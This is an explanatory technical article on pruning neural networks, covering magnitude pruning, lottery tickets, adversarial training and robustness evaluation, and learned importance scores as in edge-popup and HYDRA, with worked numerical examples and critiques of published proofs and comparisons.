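# Learned importance scores for finding robust subnetworks in neural networks

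## Pruning, adversarial examples and lottery tickets

Pruning a neural network means permanently setting many of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, to zero. One way to choose which weights to keep is to give each one an importance score, train the scores while the weights stay fixed, and keep only the weights with the highest scores. In *HYDRA*, Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained such scores on inputs that an attacker had altered to cause mistakes, aiming for a network both small and hard to fool. The approach combines two older fields, network pruning and adversarial robustness, and is closely related to the lottery ticket hypothesis, a claim about small networks inside large random ones.

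### Masks and the pruning pipeline

Let θ be the list of all N weights of a network. A mask m is a list of N zeros and ones, and θ⊙m is the entry-by-entry product, so a one keeps its weight and a zero removes it. The network with weights θ⊙m is a subnetwork of the original, dense network. If the mask keeps k weights, the pruning ratio (or sparsity) is 1 − k/N and the density is k/N. A pruning ratio of 90% leaves one weight in ten, which many papers write as 10× compression.

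The ideal mask is the one with the lowest loss on the training data among all masks with at most k ones, where the loss is a number that grows as the network's answers get worse. Trying every mask is impractical, since keeping 10 weights out of 100 already allows about 17 trillion masks, and real networks have millions of weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, moves each number a little in the direction that lowers the loss, but a mask entry can only be zero or one. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024) note in *Adversarial Pruning* that the problem is combinatorial and SGD cannot solve it directly, so every practical method takes some shortcut.

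The most popular shortcut is magnitude pruning, which removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. With four weights 0.8, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.6 and room for two, the mask is (1, 0, 0, 1). Han, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, built the now standard three-step pipeline around it:

1. Pre-training: train the dense network as usual.
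2. Pruning: remove every connection whose weight lies below a threshold.
3. Fine-tuning: train the surviving weights further, starting from the values they already have.

They wanted to reduce energy use. On the hardware of the time, fetching a 32-bit number from main memory took about 640 picojoules, against 0.9 for adding two such numbers, so a network small enough to stay on the chip would use much less energy. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they cut the classifier AlexNet from 61 million weights to 6.7 million and VGG-16 from 138 million to 10.3 million, with no loss of accuracy. Much of this reduction depended on fine-tuning. Without it, AlexNet's accuracy began to drop when about a third of the original connections remained, whereas several rounds of pruning and retraining preserved accuracy until about a tenth remained.

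Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights on the assumption that they matter least. This is roughly justified because removing a weight changes the next neuron's input by that weight times the signal passing through it, so a small weight usually means a small change. But the rule ignores how strong the signal is and how much the change affects the loss. Han and colleagues knew of two much older methods, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon, which used second derivatives of the loss to pick weights. Work on these methods suggested that they gave better accuracy than magnitude pruning, though they require more computation.

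Most of the methods below use unstructured pruning, which removes individual weights. Structured pruning removes whole filters or neurons. It is better suited to ordinary hardware, but it usually reduces accuracy more at the same pruning ratio.

### Weak lottery tickets

Up to 2018, sparse networks trained from fresh random values had ended up less accurate than the pruned originals, so it seemed necessary to train all the weights even if a tenth of them would be enough after pruning. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found an exception. They trained a network from random values θ₀, pruned its smallest weights to obtain a mask m, and then reset each surviving weight to its value in θ₀. When trained again from m⊙θ₀, the sparse network often did as well as the dense one.

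The hypothesis generalizes this. Suppose the dense network, trained from θ₀, reaches its lowest validation loss after j iterations, with test accuracy a. Then there is a mask m, with far fewer ones than the network has weights, such that training m⊙θ₀ with the mask fixed reaches its lowest validation loss in j′ ≤ j iterations, with test accuracy a′ ≥ a. Frankle and Carbin named such a subnetwork a winning ticket. Later papers, including *Double-Scoring* (Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues, 2026), call it a weak lottery ticket to distinguish it from a strong one, which is a subnetwork of a random network that performs well without any training of its weights.

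As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept each mask but drew new random starting values. On a small network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a ticket with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 2.51 times faster with the original values than with new ones, and was half a percentage point more accurate. As more weights were pruned, accuracy fell below the dense network's when 21.1% of the weights remained with new values, but not until 2.9% remained with the original ones. So the mask alone does not explain the ticket's performance, at least on these networks.

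Finding a ticket does not by itself save training time, because it requires training the larger network fully at least once. In deeper networks, the procedure worked at higher learning rates only if the rate rose gradually at the start. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still lists efficiency, scale and the lack of an agreed experimental setting among the open problems.

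### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example for a correctly classified image x is another valid image, within a distance ε of x, that the classifier assigns to a different class. The distance ε is called the perturbation budget. It is usually measured in the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the common budget is 8/255, which means the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Some papers write this as ε = 8. Benign accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images, and robust accuracy is accuracy after a specified attack has perturbed each image within the budget.

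Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, framed the defence as a game between two optimisers:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here L is the loss, y is the correct label, and E is the average over the data. The attacker solves the inner problem by finding the perturbation δ that maximizes the loss, and the defender solves the outer problem by choosing weights that keep even that worst loss small. Adversarial training alternates between the two, perturbing each batch of images and then taking an ordinary SGD step on the perturbed batch.

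Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a real network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Each step computes the direction in which changing each pixel value raises the loss, moves every value by a small amount α in that direction, and then applies the projection Π, which returns any value outside the budget to its edge. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and ε = 8.

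Their adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of benign test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for a wide network they trained only on natural images. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% against the fast gradient sign method (a one-step attack), 50.0% against seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% against twenty steps. A measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper bound on the true one, because a stronger attack could lower it.

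PGD can also miss adversarial examples that exist, which makes a weak defence look strong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two causes. The first is the fixed step size, because the result depends heavily on the value the tester picks. The second is the usual loss, cross-entropy, whose gradient vanishes when the network is very confident. Multiplying all of a network's outputs by a large constant leaves every decision unchanged but gives the attack no gradient to follow. On one published CIFAR-10 model, the gradient was zero at almost every coordinate, and dividing the outputs by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

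Their remedy is AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks with nothing for the tester to tune:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss. APGD is a version of PGD that starts with steps of 2ε and halves them whenever progress stalls.
- APGD on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, which divides the gap between the competing classes by another gap between outputs, so that rescaling the outputs changes nothing.
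- FAB, an attack that also uses gradients but works in a different way from PGD.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only queries the network, 5,000 times in this setting.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks in the ensemble fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. Piras and colleagues describe the ensemble as the current reference method.

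A network that withstands four attacks may still fail against a fifth. Certified accuracy counts only the images guaranteed to be classified correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Interval bound methods compute, layer by layer, lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value across all allowed inputs, and they certify an image if the correct class wins even in the worst combination. Randomized smoothing replaces the network's answer with the class it gives most often when random Gaussian noise is added to the input. It certifies with high probability that no perturbation below a certain ℓ2 length (ordinary straight-line distance) changes that class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a tight guarantee for this method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Certified defences sacrifice some accuracy, and in 2020 Croce and Hein judged that they could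 not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large perturbations.

### Why robust networks are harder to shrink

Robustness seems to need a bigger network than plain accuracy does. Mądry and colleagues explain that a straight line may be enough to separate two groups of points, but a robust classifier must separate the small boxes around the points, which takes a more complicated curve. In their experiments, the loss under attack fell as they repeatedly doubled the size of an MNIST network. The smallest networks failed under PGD training and gave the same class for every image, although they could learn the task well from natural images.

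In an appendix to HYDRA, Sehwag and colleagues measured how sparsity affects accuracy. They used VGG4, a small network with 0.46 million weights, and trained a separate copy from scratch for each sparsity level and each kind of training. At 75% sparsity and ε = 8, robust accuracy fell to 0.74 of the dense network's value, while benign accuracy fell to 0.92. Against a weaker attacker, with ε = 2, the robust fraction was 0.79. According to the caption, the benign accuracy curve comes from networks with benign training, so the 0.92 and the 0.74 most likely describe different networks. If so, the results compare how well two kinds of training tolerate sparsity, not how fast a single network loses each kind of accuracy. Larger networks lost less at the same sparsity, but their robust accuracy still fell faster than their benign accuracy.

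*Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports a more drastic case. With natural training, a narrow MNIST network reached 98.25% benign accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. With adversarial training, it scored 11.35% on both. Of the 10,000 digits in the MNIST test set, 1,135 are ones, so this network was probably answering "one" every time, the same kind of collapse that Mądry and colleagues describe. But when Ye and colleagues pruned a network four times as wide to the same narrow size during adversarial training, it reached 96.22% benign and 89.41% robust accuracy.

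A narrow network can therefore be robust, but training it alone from a random start does not make it so. Following the lottery ticket hypothesis, Ye and colleagues also started the small network from the initial weights it would have inherited from the large one, and it still did not become robust. However, they removed whole filters, whereas Frankle and Carbin removed single weights, so the result is a reason for caution in applying the hypothesis to adversarial training but hardly refutes it. The practical lesson is to train a large network and prune it to get a small robust one.

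### Robust pruning before learned scores

The most direct way to make a network both small and robust is to keep the pipeline of Han and colleagues and change the loss. In *Towards Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2019) pre-trained networks adversarially, then removed the smallest weights in 40 small steps, with five epochs (passes through the training data) of adversarial fine-tuning after each. Across four networks on CIFAR-10, 10× compression preserved on average 93% of the benign accuracy and 92.5% of the robust accuracy. When certifiable training replaced adversarial training, the same compression preserved 85% of the certified accuracy. The tests of robust accuracy used a 10-step PGD attack with settings similar to those used in training, which is mild compared with AutoAttack.

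In the same experiments, the ordinary pipeline lost robustness mainly through fine-tuning on benign images. Pruning alone did moderate damage. On an adversarially trained VGG16, robust accuracy lost 5% of its value at a pruning ratio of 49%, and benign accuracy did so at 59%. Repeated rounds of pruning and benign fine-tuning preserved benign accuracy but reduced robust accuracy towards zero. In a network with certifiable training, five epochs of benign training cut certified accuracy from 51% to 6.5%, even though no weights were removed. To produce a robust network, a pipeline therefore has to use a robust loss in fine-tuning too.

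Ye and colleagues went a step further and pruned while the adversarial training was still running. They used the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), a technique that splits a hard constrained problem into easier pieces. It works with two versions of the weights, θ, which training adjusts freely, and z, which must respect the sparsity limit, plus a running record u of the disagreement between them. Each round has three updates:

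1. Adjust θ by gradient descent on the adversarial loss plus a penalty (ρ/2)‖θ − z + u‖², which pulls θ towards the sparse version. The constant ρ sets the strength of the pull.
2. Set z to the sparse list closest to θ + u. For single weights this has an exact answer: in each layer, keep the entries of θ + u with the largest magnitude and set the rest to zero.
3. Add the remaining difference θ − z to u.

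Unlike a single cut, this method lets the weights adapt before they are removed. Removing single weights preserved both accuracies better than removing filters or columns did. *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries* (2021) reports that robustness still fell as compression rose, although a large pruned network was more robust than an unpruned one with about as many weights.

In *Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Gui and colleagues widened the constraint to cover jointly pruning, factorisation (writing a large weight matrix as a product of smaller ones) and quantisation (storing each weight with fewer bits). Their framework, ATMC, minimises the adversarial loss under this constraint. According to the review *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023), they too concluded that compression can maintain accuracy and robustness if the method takes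 robustness into account, but that naive compression may reduce robustness.

All of these methods train the weights with an adversarial loss but still choose which ones to drop by magnitude. Sehwag and colleagues' main criticism in HYDRA is that researchers took this rule from benign training and applied it unchanged to robust training. Ye and colleagues had already given reason to doubt the rule when they found that their adversarially trained VGG-16 had fewer weights near zero than the naturally trained one and remarked that such a network seems harder to prune.

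## What an importance score is and how it is learned

Training adjusts each weight's importance score according to how much the weight lowers or raises the loss. The score never multiplies the signal, so a small weight can have a higher score than a large one.

### Why gradient descent cannot train a mask directly

Suppose a layer has four weights with scores 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, and keeps the two with the highest scores. Raising the third score from 0.5 to 0.51 does not change the ranking, the mask or the loss, so the gradient of the loss with respect to that score is zero. Raising it above 0.6 changes the mask, and the loss jumps. As a function of the scores, the loss consists of flat regions separated by jumps. The gradient is zero in every flat region, so ordinary gradient descent would never change a score.

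One alternative is to remove each weight in turn and measure the loss. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018) point out in *SNIP* that this needs one pass over the data for every weight plus one for the full network, which means millions of passes.

The usual way around the problem is the straight-through estimator. The forward pass applies the hard keep-or-drop step unchanged, and the backward pass treats it as the identity function, with a slope of one. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, credit the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. They used it to train 2,000 random on-off units that switched parts of a network on about 10% of the time. On MNIST it gave a test error of 1.39%, the lowest of the seven variants they compared. They warned that the estimator is biased, meaning that its average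 differs from the true gradient. It has the right sign with a single layer of such units, but they found no such guarantee when the gradient passes through more layers.

*A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) notes that researchers use the term "straight-through estimator" in two senses. One is a gradient estimator derived for units that switch on at random with some probability. The other replaces the slope of a hard step with a constant, usually one. Score training with a fixed ranking uses this second, cruder version. There is no randomness to average over, and the true gradient is zero, so the estimator is a substitute for the gradient. It still measures the rate at which the loss would change if a mask entry could take values between zero and one.

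### Edge-popup step by step

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, turned this into an algorithm called edge-popup. Consider one neuron that receives signals z₁, z₂, … from the previous layer through weights w₁, w₂, …. With mask entries mᵢ, its total input is

I = Σᵢ mᵢ wᵢ zᵢ

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw all the weights at random and fix them. Give each weight wᵢ a score sᵢ.
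2. In each layer, set mᵢ = 1 for the k% of weights with the highest scores and mᵢ = 0 for the rest. Run a mini-batch (a small sample of the training data) through this subnetwork and compute the loss L.
3. Work backwards through the network to find ∂L/∂I for each neuron, the rate at which the loss rises with that neuron's input.
4. Update every score: sᵢ ← sᵢ − α(∂L/∂I)·wᵢ·zᵢ, where α is the step size.
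5. Repeat from step 2 with the next mini-batch. The final ranking defines the subnetwork.

For a mini-batch, the update adds up the gradients from all the examples. Ramanujan and colleagues used the same k in every layer and fixed the parameters of batch normalisation, a standard operation that rescales the signals between layers. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the method found accurate subnetworks in networks with untrained weights. The update does not require random weights, however. According to *Movement Pruning* (Sanh, Wolf and Rush, 2020), earlier work had learned scores for the fixed weights of a pre-trained network.

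The product wᵢzᵢ is what the weight adds to the neuron's input, or would add if the network kept it. The update does not contain mᵢ, so dropped weights receive it too. If a dropped weight would move the input in a direction that lowers the loss, its score rises, and the weight returns once its score passes that of a kept weight. Ordinary training of the weights cannot bring a dropped weight back this way, because the gradient for wᵢ is (∂L/∂I)·mᵢ·zᵢ, which is zero whenever mᵢ is zero.

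Here is one step for a single neuron that keeps two of its four weights. The target output is 1, the loss is ½(I − 1)², and the step size is 0.1.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight w | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Input z | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Contribution w·z | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| Old score | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Change in score | +0.065 | −0.104 | +0.104 | −0.039 |
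| New score | 0.965 | 0.496 | 0.604 | 0.061 |

At the start, the neuron keeps weights 1 and 2, so its output is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 and the loss is 0.845. The gradient ∂L/∂I is −0.3 − 1 = −1.3, so each score changes by 0.13 times its weight's contribution. Weight 2 moves the output away from the target, so its score falls. Weight 3 would move the output towards it, so its score rises even though the neuron is not using it. Weight 3 now ranks second and replaces weight 2. The output becomes 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, and the loss falls to 0.045.

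### Why a swap should lower the loss

Ramanujan and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, replacing a kept weight j with a dropped weight i at the same neuron always lowers the loss on the mini-batch that caused the swap. Here s̃ denotes the scores after the update.

Before the update sᵢ < sⱼ, and after it s̃ᵢ > s̃ⱼ. Score i must therefore have risen by more than score j:

s̃ᵢ − sᵢ > s̃ⱼ − sⱼ

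Substituting the update rule for both sides gives

−α(∂L/∂I)·wᵢzᵢ > −α(∂L/∂I)·wⱼzⱼ

and dividing by −α, which reverses the inequality, gives

(∂L/∂I)·(wᵢzᵢ − wⱼzⱼ) < 0

The bracket is exactly the amount by which the swap changes the neuron's input, Ĩ − I. If the loss is smooth and this change is small, then

L(Ĩ) ≈ L(I) + (∂L/∂I)·(Ĩ − I) < L(I)

A more general version covers any number of swaps within one layer. As many weights enter the subnetwork as leave it, so we can pair each entering weight with a leaving one and apply the same inequality to each pair.

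### Where the proof's conditions fail

The condition least likely to hold is that the change in the input is small. In ordinary gradient descent, a smaller step size makes the change smaller and the approximation better. In edge-popup, a swap adds one whole weight and removes another, and a smaller step size only delays it. In the example, the swap changes the input by 1.6 whatever the value of α. The approximation predicts that the loss will fall by 2.08, which is impossible because the loss was only 0.845 and cannot be negative. The loss actually falls by 0.8, but the proof does not explain this improvement.

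Further steps with the same inputs can make the mask worse. The output is now 1.3, a little above the target, so ∂L/∂I is 0.3 and the scores move back. After three steps they are (0.920, 0.568, 0.532, 0.088), and weight 2 replaces weight 3. By the approximation, the loss should fall by 0.48, but it rises from 0.045 to 0.845. One step later weight 3 returns, and the cycle starts again. Weights 1 and 3 give the lowest loss of the six possible pairs, so in this case the algorithm reaches the best mask but doesn't stay there. Shrinking the step size during training, as Ramanujan and colleagues did with SGD, eventually stops the cycling, but not necessarily at the better mask.

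Four weights are an extreme case because a neuron in a real network often has hundreds of inputs, so a single swap usually changes their sum only slightly. But many weights can swap in the same step, and their combined effect may be large.

The loss is also not smooth everywhere, though this is a lesser problem. The common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, has a kink at zero. If a swap moves a neuron's input across the kink, the gradient on one side does not predict the loss on the other.

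The proof also requires the rest of the subnetwork to stay fixed, but edge-popup updates all layers at once. A swap in an early layer changes the signals z that reach later layers, so the calculation for a later swap uses outdated signals. The proof ignores momentum too, which mixes gradients from earlier mini-batches into each update. Ramanujan and colleagues used momentum of 0.9 in their CIFAR-10 experiments, so a score could rise because of earlier batches even if the current one would lower it.

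There is also a gap between the formula and the published code, which ranks weights by the absolute value of the score. The code takes the gradient through the absolute value too, so the size of a score follows the rule in step 4 until the score reaches zero. If an update crosses zero, the size can grow when it should shrink. For example, a score of 0.02 that should fall by 0.1 becomes −0.08, which is larger in absolute value, so the weight moves up the ranking instead of down. Sanh and colleagues show that the guarantee also fails if a method ranks by absolute value but updates the raw score. In practice, the harm seems small. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in ten classes, Christopherson and colleagues reached 73.9% accuracy with absolute values and 72.6% without them, at a pruning ratio of 90%.

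### Why there is no guarantee of the best mask

Even if every condition held, the theorem would guarantee only that each swap improves the loss on one mini-batch, and the opposite swap may improve it on the next. A sequence of improving swaps can also end at a mask that no single swap improves, even though a very different mask would be much better. Christopherson and colleagues make the same point about their variant of edge-popup. They prove that it can represent every mask, but not that training will find the best one. The mask that training finds also depends on the initial scores.

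The update rule can also cut neurons off. If the subnetwork drops every weight leading into a ReLU neuron without a bias term, the neuron outputs zero. Every outgoing weight then has z = 0, so its score stops changing. If the subnetwork also drops every outgoing weight, no gradient reaches the neuron, and the incoming scores stop changing too. The neuron can then return only if the scores of other weights fall below those of its own weights. A dropped weight can recover easily when the neurons at both ends are still active, but if a whole path is missing, its scores may never update.

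### How other methods score weights

Other pruning methods also rank or select weights by some number. They differ mainly in what training changes and what it leaves alone.

| Method | What training optimises | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning | The weights, before and after pruning | The ranking rule, and usually the mask during fine-tuning |
| One-shot saliency | The kept weights, after pruning | The scores and the mask, once computed |
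| Edge-popup | The scores | The weights |
| Movement pruning | The weights and the scores together | The rule that turns scores into a mask |
| Supermask sampling | A keep-probability for each weight | The weights |
| Relaxed Bernoulli gates | The centre of a noisy gate on each weight | The weights and the noise level |

In magnitude pruning, the score is |w|, so it changes only when the weight changes. If the weights are fixed, the mask is the same for every task. For the four weights above, magnitude pruning keeps weights 1 and 3, which happens to be the best pair for a target of 1. It keeps the same pair for a target of −1, with a loss of 2.645. For that target, edge-popup starts from the same scores but switches to weights 2 and 4 after 15 steps, with a loss of 0.005.

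Ramanujan and colleagues adapted their proof from Discovering Neural Wirings, an earlier method that applied the straight-through update to the weights themselves and kept the largest ones. It could not search for a mask on fixed weights, because changing a weight's rank meant changing its value.

#### One-shot saliency

Lee and colleagues' method SNIP computes its scores once, before training. It sets every mask entry to one and calculates ∂L/∂mᵢ on a single mini-batch, which held 128 images in their CIFAR-10 experiments. The score is the absolute value of this derivative, |wᵢ·∂L/∂wᵢ|. SNIP keeps the weights with the highest scores and then trains them as usual.

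Edge-popup uses the same derivative but keeps its sign, and computes it at the current subnetwork over many mini-batches. SNIP ignores the sign because Lee and colleagues intended to train the weights afterwards, and training can correct a weight that has a strong harmful effect. If the weights stay fixed, such a weight is not worth keeping. Applied to the four weights above, SNIP gives scores of 0.40, 0.64, 0.64 and 0.24, and keeps weights 2 and 3. Their contributions cancel, so the output is 0 and the loss is 0.5, compared with 0.045 for weights 1 and 3.

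Wang, Zhang and Grosse (2020), in *Picking Winning Tickets Before Training by Preserving Gradient Flow*, argue that there is little reason to preserve an untrained network's loss, as SNIP does, because that loss is no better than chance. They also found that SNIP tends to remove nearly all the weights in one layer at high pruning ratios such as 99%. Their method, GraSP, is designed to keep the gradients large after pruning so that the sparse network trains quickly. It computes the scores −θ⊙(Hg), where θ is the vector of weights, g is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and removes the weights with the highest scores. H captures how weights depend on one another, and Hg can be computed without building the whole matrix. GraSP removed 80% of the weights of a VGG-16 on ImageNet before training, with a 1.6% drop in final accuracy.

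SNIP and GraSP look for subnetworks that will train well, rather than ones that are already accurate. Christopherson and colleagues compared them with edge-popup on Fashion-MNIST at a pruning ratio of 90%. Without weight training, the SNIP subnetwork was 9.5% accurate and the GraSP subnetwork 11.3%, both close to chance, while the edge-popup subnetwork reached 77.7%. After the remaining weights were trained, the SNIP and GraSP subnetworks both exceeded 83%, so low accuracy before training is not evidence that these methods choose masks that train poorly.

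#### Movement pruning

Sanh and colleagues designed movement pruning for language models that someone has already trained on general text and now wants to adapt to a specific task. It uses the same straight-through update as edge-popup, but the weights train at the same time as the scores. If we leave out the mask, the score after many steps is

s = −α Σₜ (∂L/∂w)ₜ · wₜ

A term in this sum is positive when gradient descent pushes the weight away from zero, and negative when it pushes the weight towards zero. Movement pruning therefore keeps weights that are growing in magnitude, whereas magnitude pruning keeps weights that are already large. Movement pruning suits models adapted to a new task, because their weights stay close to the pre-trained values, so the magnitudes carry little information about that task. Edge-popup uses the same sum but keeps the weights fixed, so each term shows which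 way gradient descent would push the weight if it were trained.

The advantage depends on how much the method prunes. Sanh and colleagues tested BERT, a language model with about 84 million weights, on a question-answering task that scores answers by their overlap with the correct text. With 3% of the weights left, magnitude pruning scored 54.5 and movement pruning scored 76.3. A version of movement pruning that keeps weights above a score threshold, instead of keeping a fixed share, scored 79.9. With more than 70% of the weights left, magnitude pruning did better than the other methods.

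Their appendix extends the swap proof to the case where the weights are also trained. It assumes that a small learning rate for the weights keeps the change in each neuron's input small. A small learning rate does not guarantee this because, as in edge-popup, a swap adds or removes a whole weight at any learning rate.

Christopherson and colleagues applied movement pruning to a network, then reset the weights to their initial random values. The resulting subnetwork had 76.3% accuracy, close to edge-popup's 77.7%. So a mask learned while the weights are changing can still be useful for the initial weights, at least on this small network.

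#### Supermask sampling

Edge-popup builds on a method that used probabilities instead of a ranking. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2019) defines a supermask as a mask that makes an untrained network more accurate than chance. Even simple rules can produce one. One such rule keeps the weights that ended ordinary training with a large magnitude and their original sign, then resets them to their initial values. The resulting network reached about 80% accuracy on MNIST.

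To improve on this, they fixed the random weights and gave each one a number a, which SGD trains. On every forward pass, the network keeps each weight with probability σ(a), where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The best learned masks reached 95.3% accuracy on MNIST and 65.4% on CIFAR-10. Scaling up the kept weights to compensate for the missing ones raised the best CIFAR-10 result to 76.3%, compared with 78.3% for the same network with trained weights.

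Zhou and colleagues could influence how many weights the method keeps only through the starting value of a, and their masks removed between 7% and 89% of the weights. The method also needed learning rates of 20 to 100, far above the usual values. Ramanujan and colleagues suspected that sampling was a limitation, because in a large network the algorithm will almost never sample the same subnetwork twice, which makes its gradients noisy. Edge-popup therefore uses a fixed ranking instead.

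#### Relaxed Bernoulli gates

Tsayag and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates*, return to random gates but avoid the hard step during training. Each fixed weight is multiplied by a gate

g = max(0, min(1, μ + ε))

where μ is the trainable centre and ε is fresh Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Between 0 and 1 the gate has an ordinary slope, so gradient descent can train μ without a straight-through estimator. At the starting value μ = 0.5, the gate falls in this range on about 68% of draws. On the other draws the loss has no gradient with respect to μ, but new noise can bring the gate back into range on the next pass. The training objective adds a penalty on the expected number of open gates, Σ Φ(μ/0.5), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The strength of the penalty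 influences the final density, but does not fix it in advance as k does in edge-popup.

After training, the method removes the noise and returns to a hard threshold, keeping every weight with μ > 0. A gate with μ = 0.3 multiplies its weight by about 0.37 on average during training, but the final binary mask multiplies it by 1. The final subnetwork can therefore differ from the network whose loss was reduced during training.

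Tsayag and Lindenbaum report 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a Wide ResNet-50 with 90.5% of its weights removed, and list edge-popup at the same accuracy with 50% removed. Their comparison includes no edge-popup result with close to 90% of the weights removed, so we can't tell how much accuracy edge-popup would lose at that level. They also cite Ramanujan and colleagues for the edge-popup figure, but Ramanujan and colleagues describe using Wide ResNet-50 on ImageNet and smaller networks on CIFAR-10. The new gates do produce sparse, fairly accurate subnetworks from fixed random weights, but showing that they outperform learned scores would require running both methods on the same network at the same density.

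## Choosing weights with an adversarial loss: HYDRA

HYDRA uses edge-popup's update rule but starts from adversarially trained weights instead of random ones. It learns the scores on perturbed images, then trains the remaining weights again.

### The objective and the algorithm

Sehwag and colleagues take the weights θ of a trained network and look for the mask m that solves

min over m of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ⊙m, x + δ, y) ], where m has at most k ones

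HYDRA prunes a network using the same min-max objective as adversarial training, but it holds the weights fixed and chooses only which of them to keep. The objective also works with other robust losses, including those that lead to certified accuracy. Like edge-popup, HYDRA trains importance scores instead of training the mask directly.

The full procedure has five steps. The numbers of epochs are those for CIFAR-10.

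1. Pre-train the dense network adversarially for 100 epochs.
2. Give each weight a starting score of √(6/fan-in) · θᵢ / max|θ|. The maximum runs over the weights in the same layer, and the fan-in is the number of inputs to each neuron in that layer.
3. Fix the weights and train the scores for 20 epochs. For each mini-batch, run PGD against the current subnetwork, compute the loss on the perturbed images, and update every score with the straight-through estimator.
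4. In every layer, keep the same share of weights, choosing those whose scores have the largest absolute values.
5. Fine-tune the surviving weights adversarially for 100 epochs, starting from their pre-trained values.

In step 4, a layer l with N_l weights keeps k_l = d·N_l of them, rounded to a whole number, where d is the target density. Then mᵢ = 1 if |sᵢ| is among the k_l largest absolute scores in the layer, and mᵢ = 0 otherwise. The paper instead puts the cut-off at percentile 100 − p for a pruning ratio of p%, which is ambiguous. At p = 99 the cut-off is the 1st percentile, and counting up from the smallest score would keep 99% of the weights rather than 1%. The accompanying text makes clear that the weights with the highest scores are kept.

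Sehwag and colleagues prune an equal share of each layer because the fully connected layers can hold most of the parameters, and they wanted to stop the algorithm from making most of its cuts there. Their version of VGG16 has 15.3 million weights, so a pruning ratio of 99% leaves about 153,000.

### Why the scores start from the trained weights

Within each layer, HYDRA's starting scores are proportional to the weights, so the first mask is the one magnitude pruning would choose. Comparing HYDRA with magnitude pruning therefore measures what the 20 epochs of search add.

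The factor √(6/fan-in) comes from a standard recipe for initialising weights. In the first layer of VGG16, each neuron has 27 inputs (a 3 × 3 patch in three colours), and the largest starting score is 0.47. In a later layer with 512 input channels, the fan-in is 4,608 and the largest starting score is 0.036. Multiplying all the scores in a layer by a constant preserves their ranking but changes how far one gradient step can move a weight up or down that ranking, so the factor works much like a separate learning rate for each layer.

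Sehwag and colleagues tested the factor on VGG16 at 99% pruning, before any fine-tuning. Adding it raised benign accuracy from 57.9% to 66.8% and robust accuracy from 31.6% to 35.8%. Replacing the 6 with other values from 4 to 14 gave robust accuracies between 33.2% and 35.7%, with no clear trend, so the exact constant probably matters little.

Starting the scores from the trained weights matters more than the constant. With four common kinds of random starting scores, the search converged more slowly and to worse masks. Sehwag and colleagues attribute this to smaller gradients throughout the search. This describes the difference more than it explains it, and two of the conference's reviewers asked for a better reason. A plausible one is that, at 99% pruning, random scores keep a random 1% of the trained weights. The search then has to find a working network before it can improve it, and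 many paths through the network have no surviving weights, so their scores get no gradient.

### How an adversarial loss can prefer a smaller weight

An invented example shows why the attacker can change the choice. Suppose a neuron may keep only one of two weights, and the correct class wins by the margin wx, where x is the input to the weight. The first weight is w = 2 with input x = 0.6, and the second is w = 0.7 with input x = 1.5. An attacker who can shift each input by up to ε lowers the margin by ε|w|, so the worst-case margin is

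wx − ε|w|

With no attacker (ε = 0), the first weight is the better choice because it gives a margin of 1.2, while the second gives 1.05. At ε = 0.5, the first gives 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.20 and the second gives 1.05 − 0.35 = 0.70. The second weight becomes the better choice once ε exceeds about 0.12, but magnitude pruning keeps the first at any ε.

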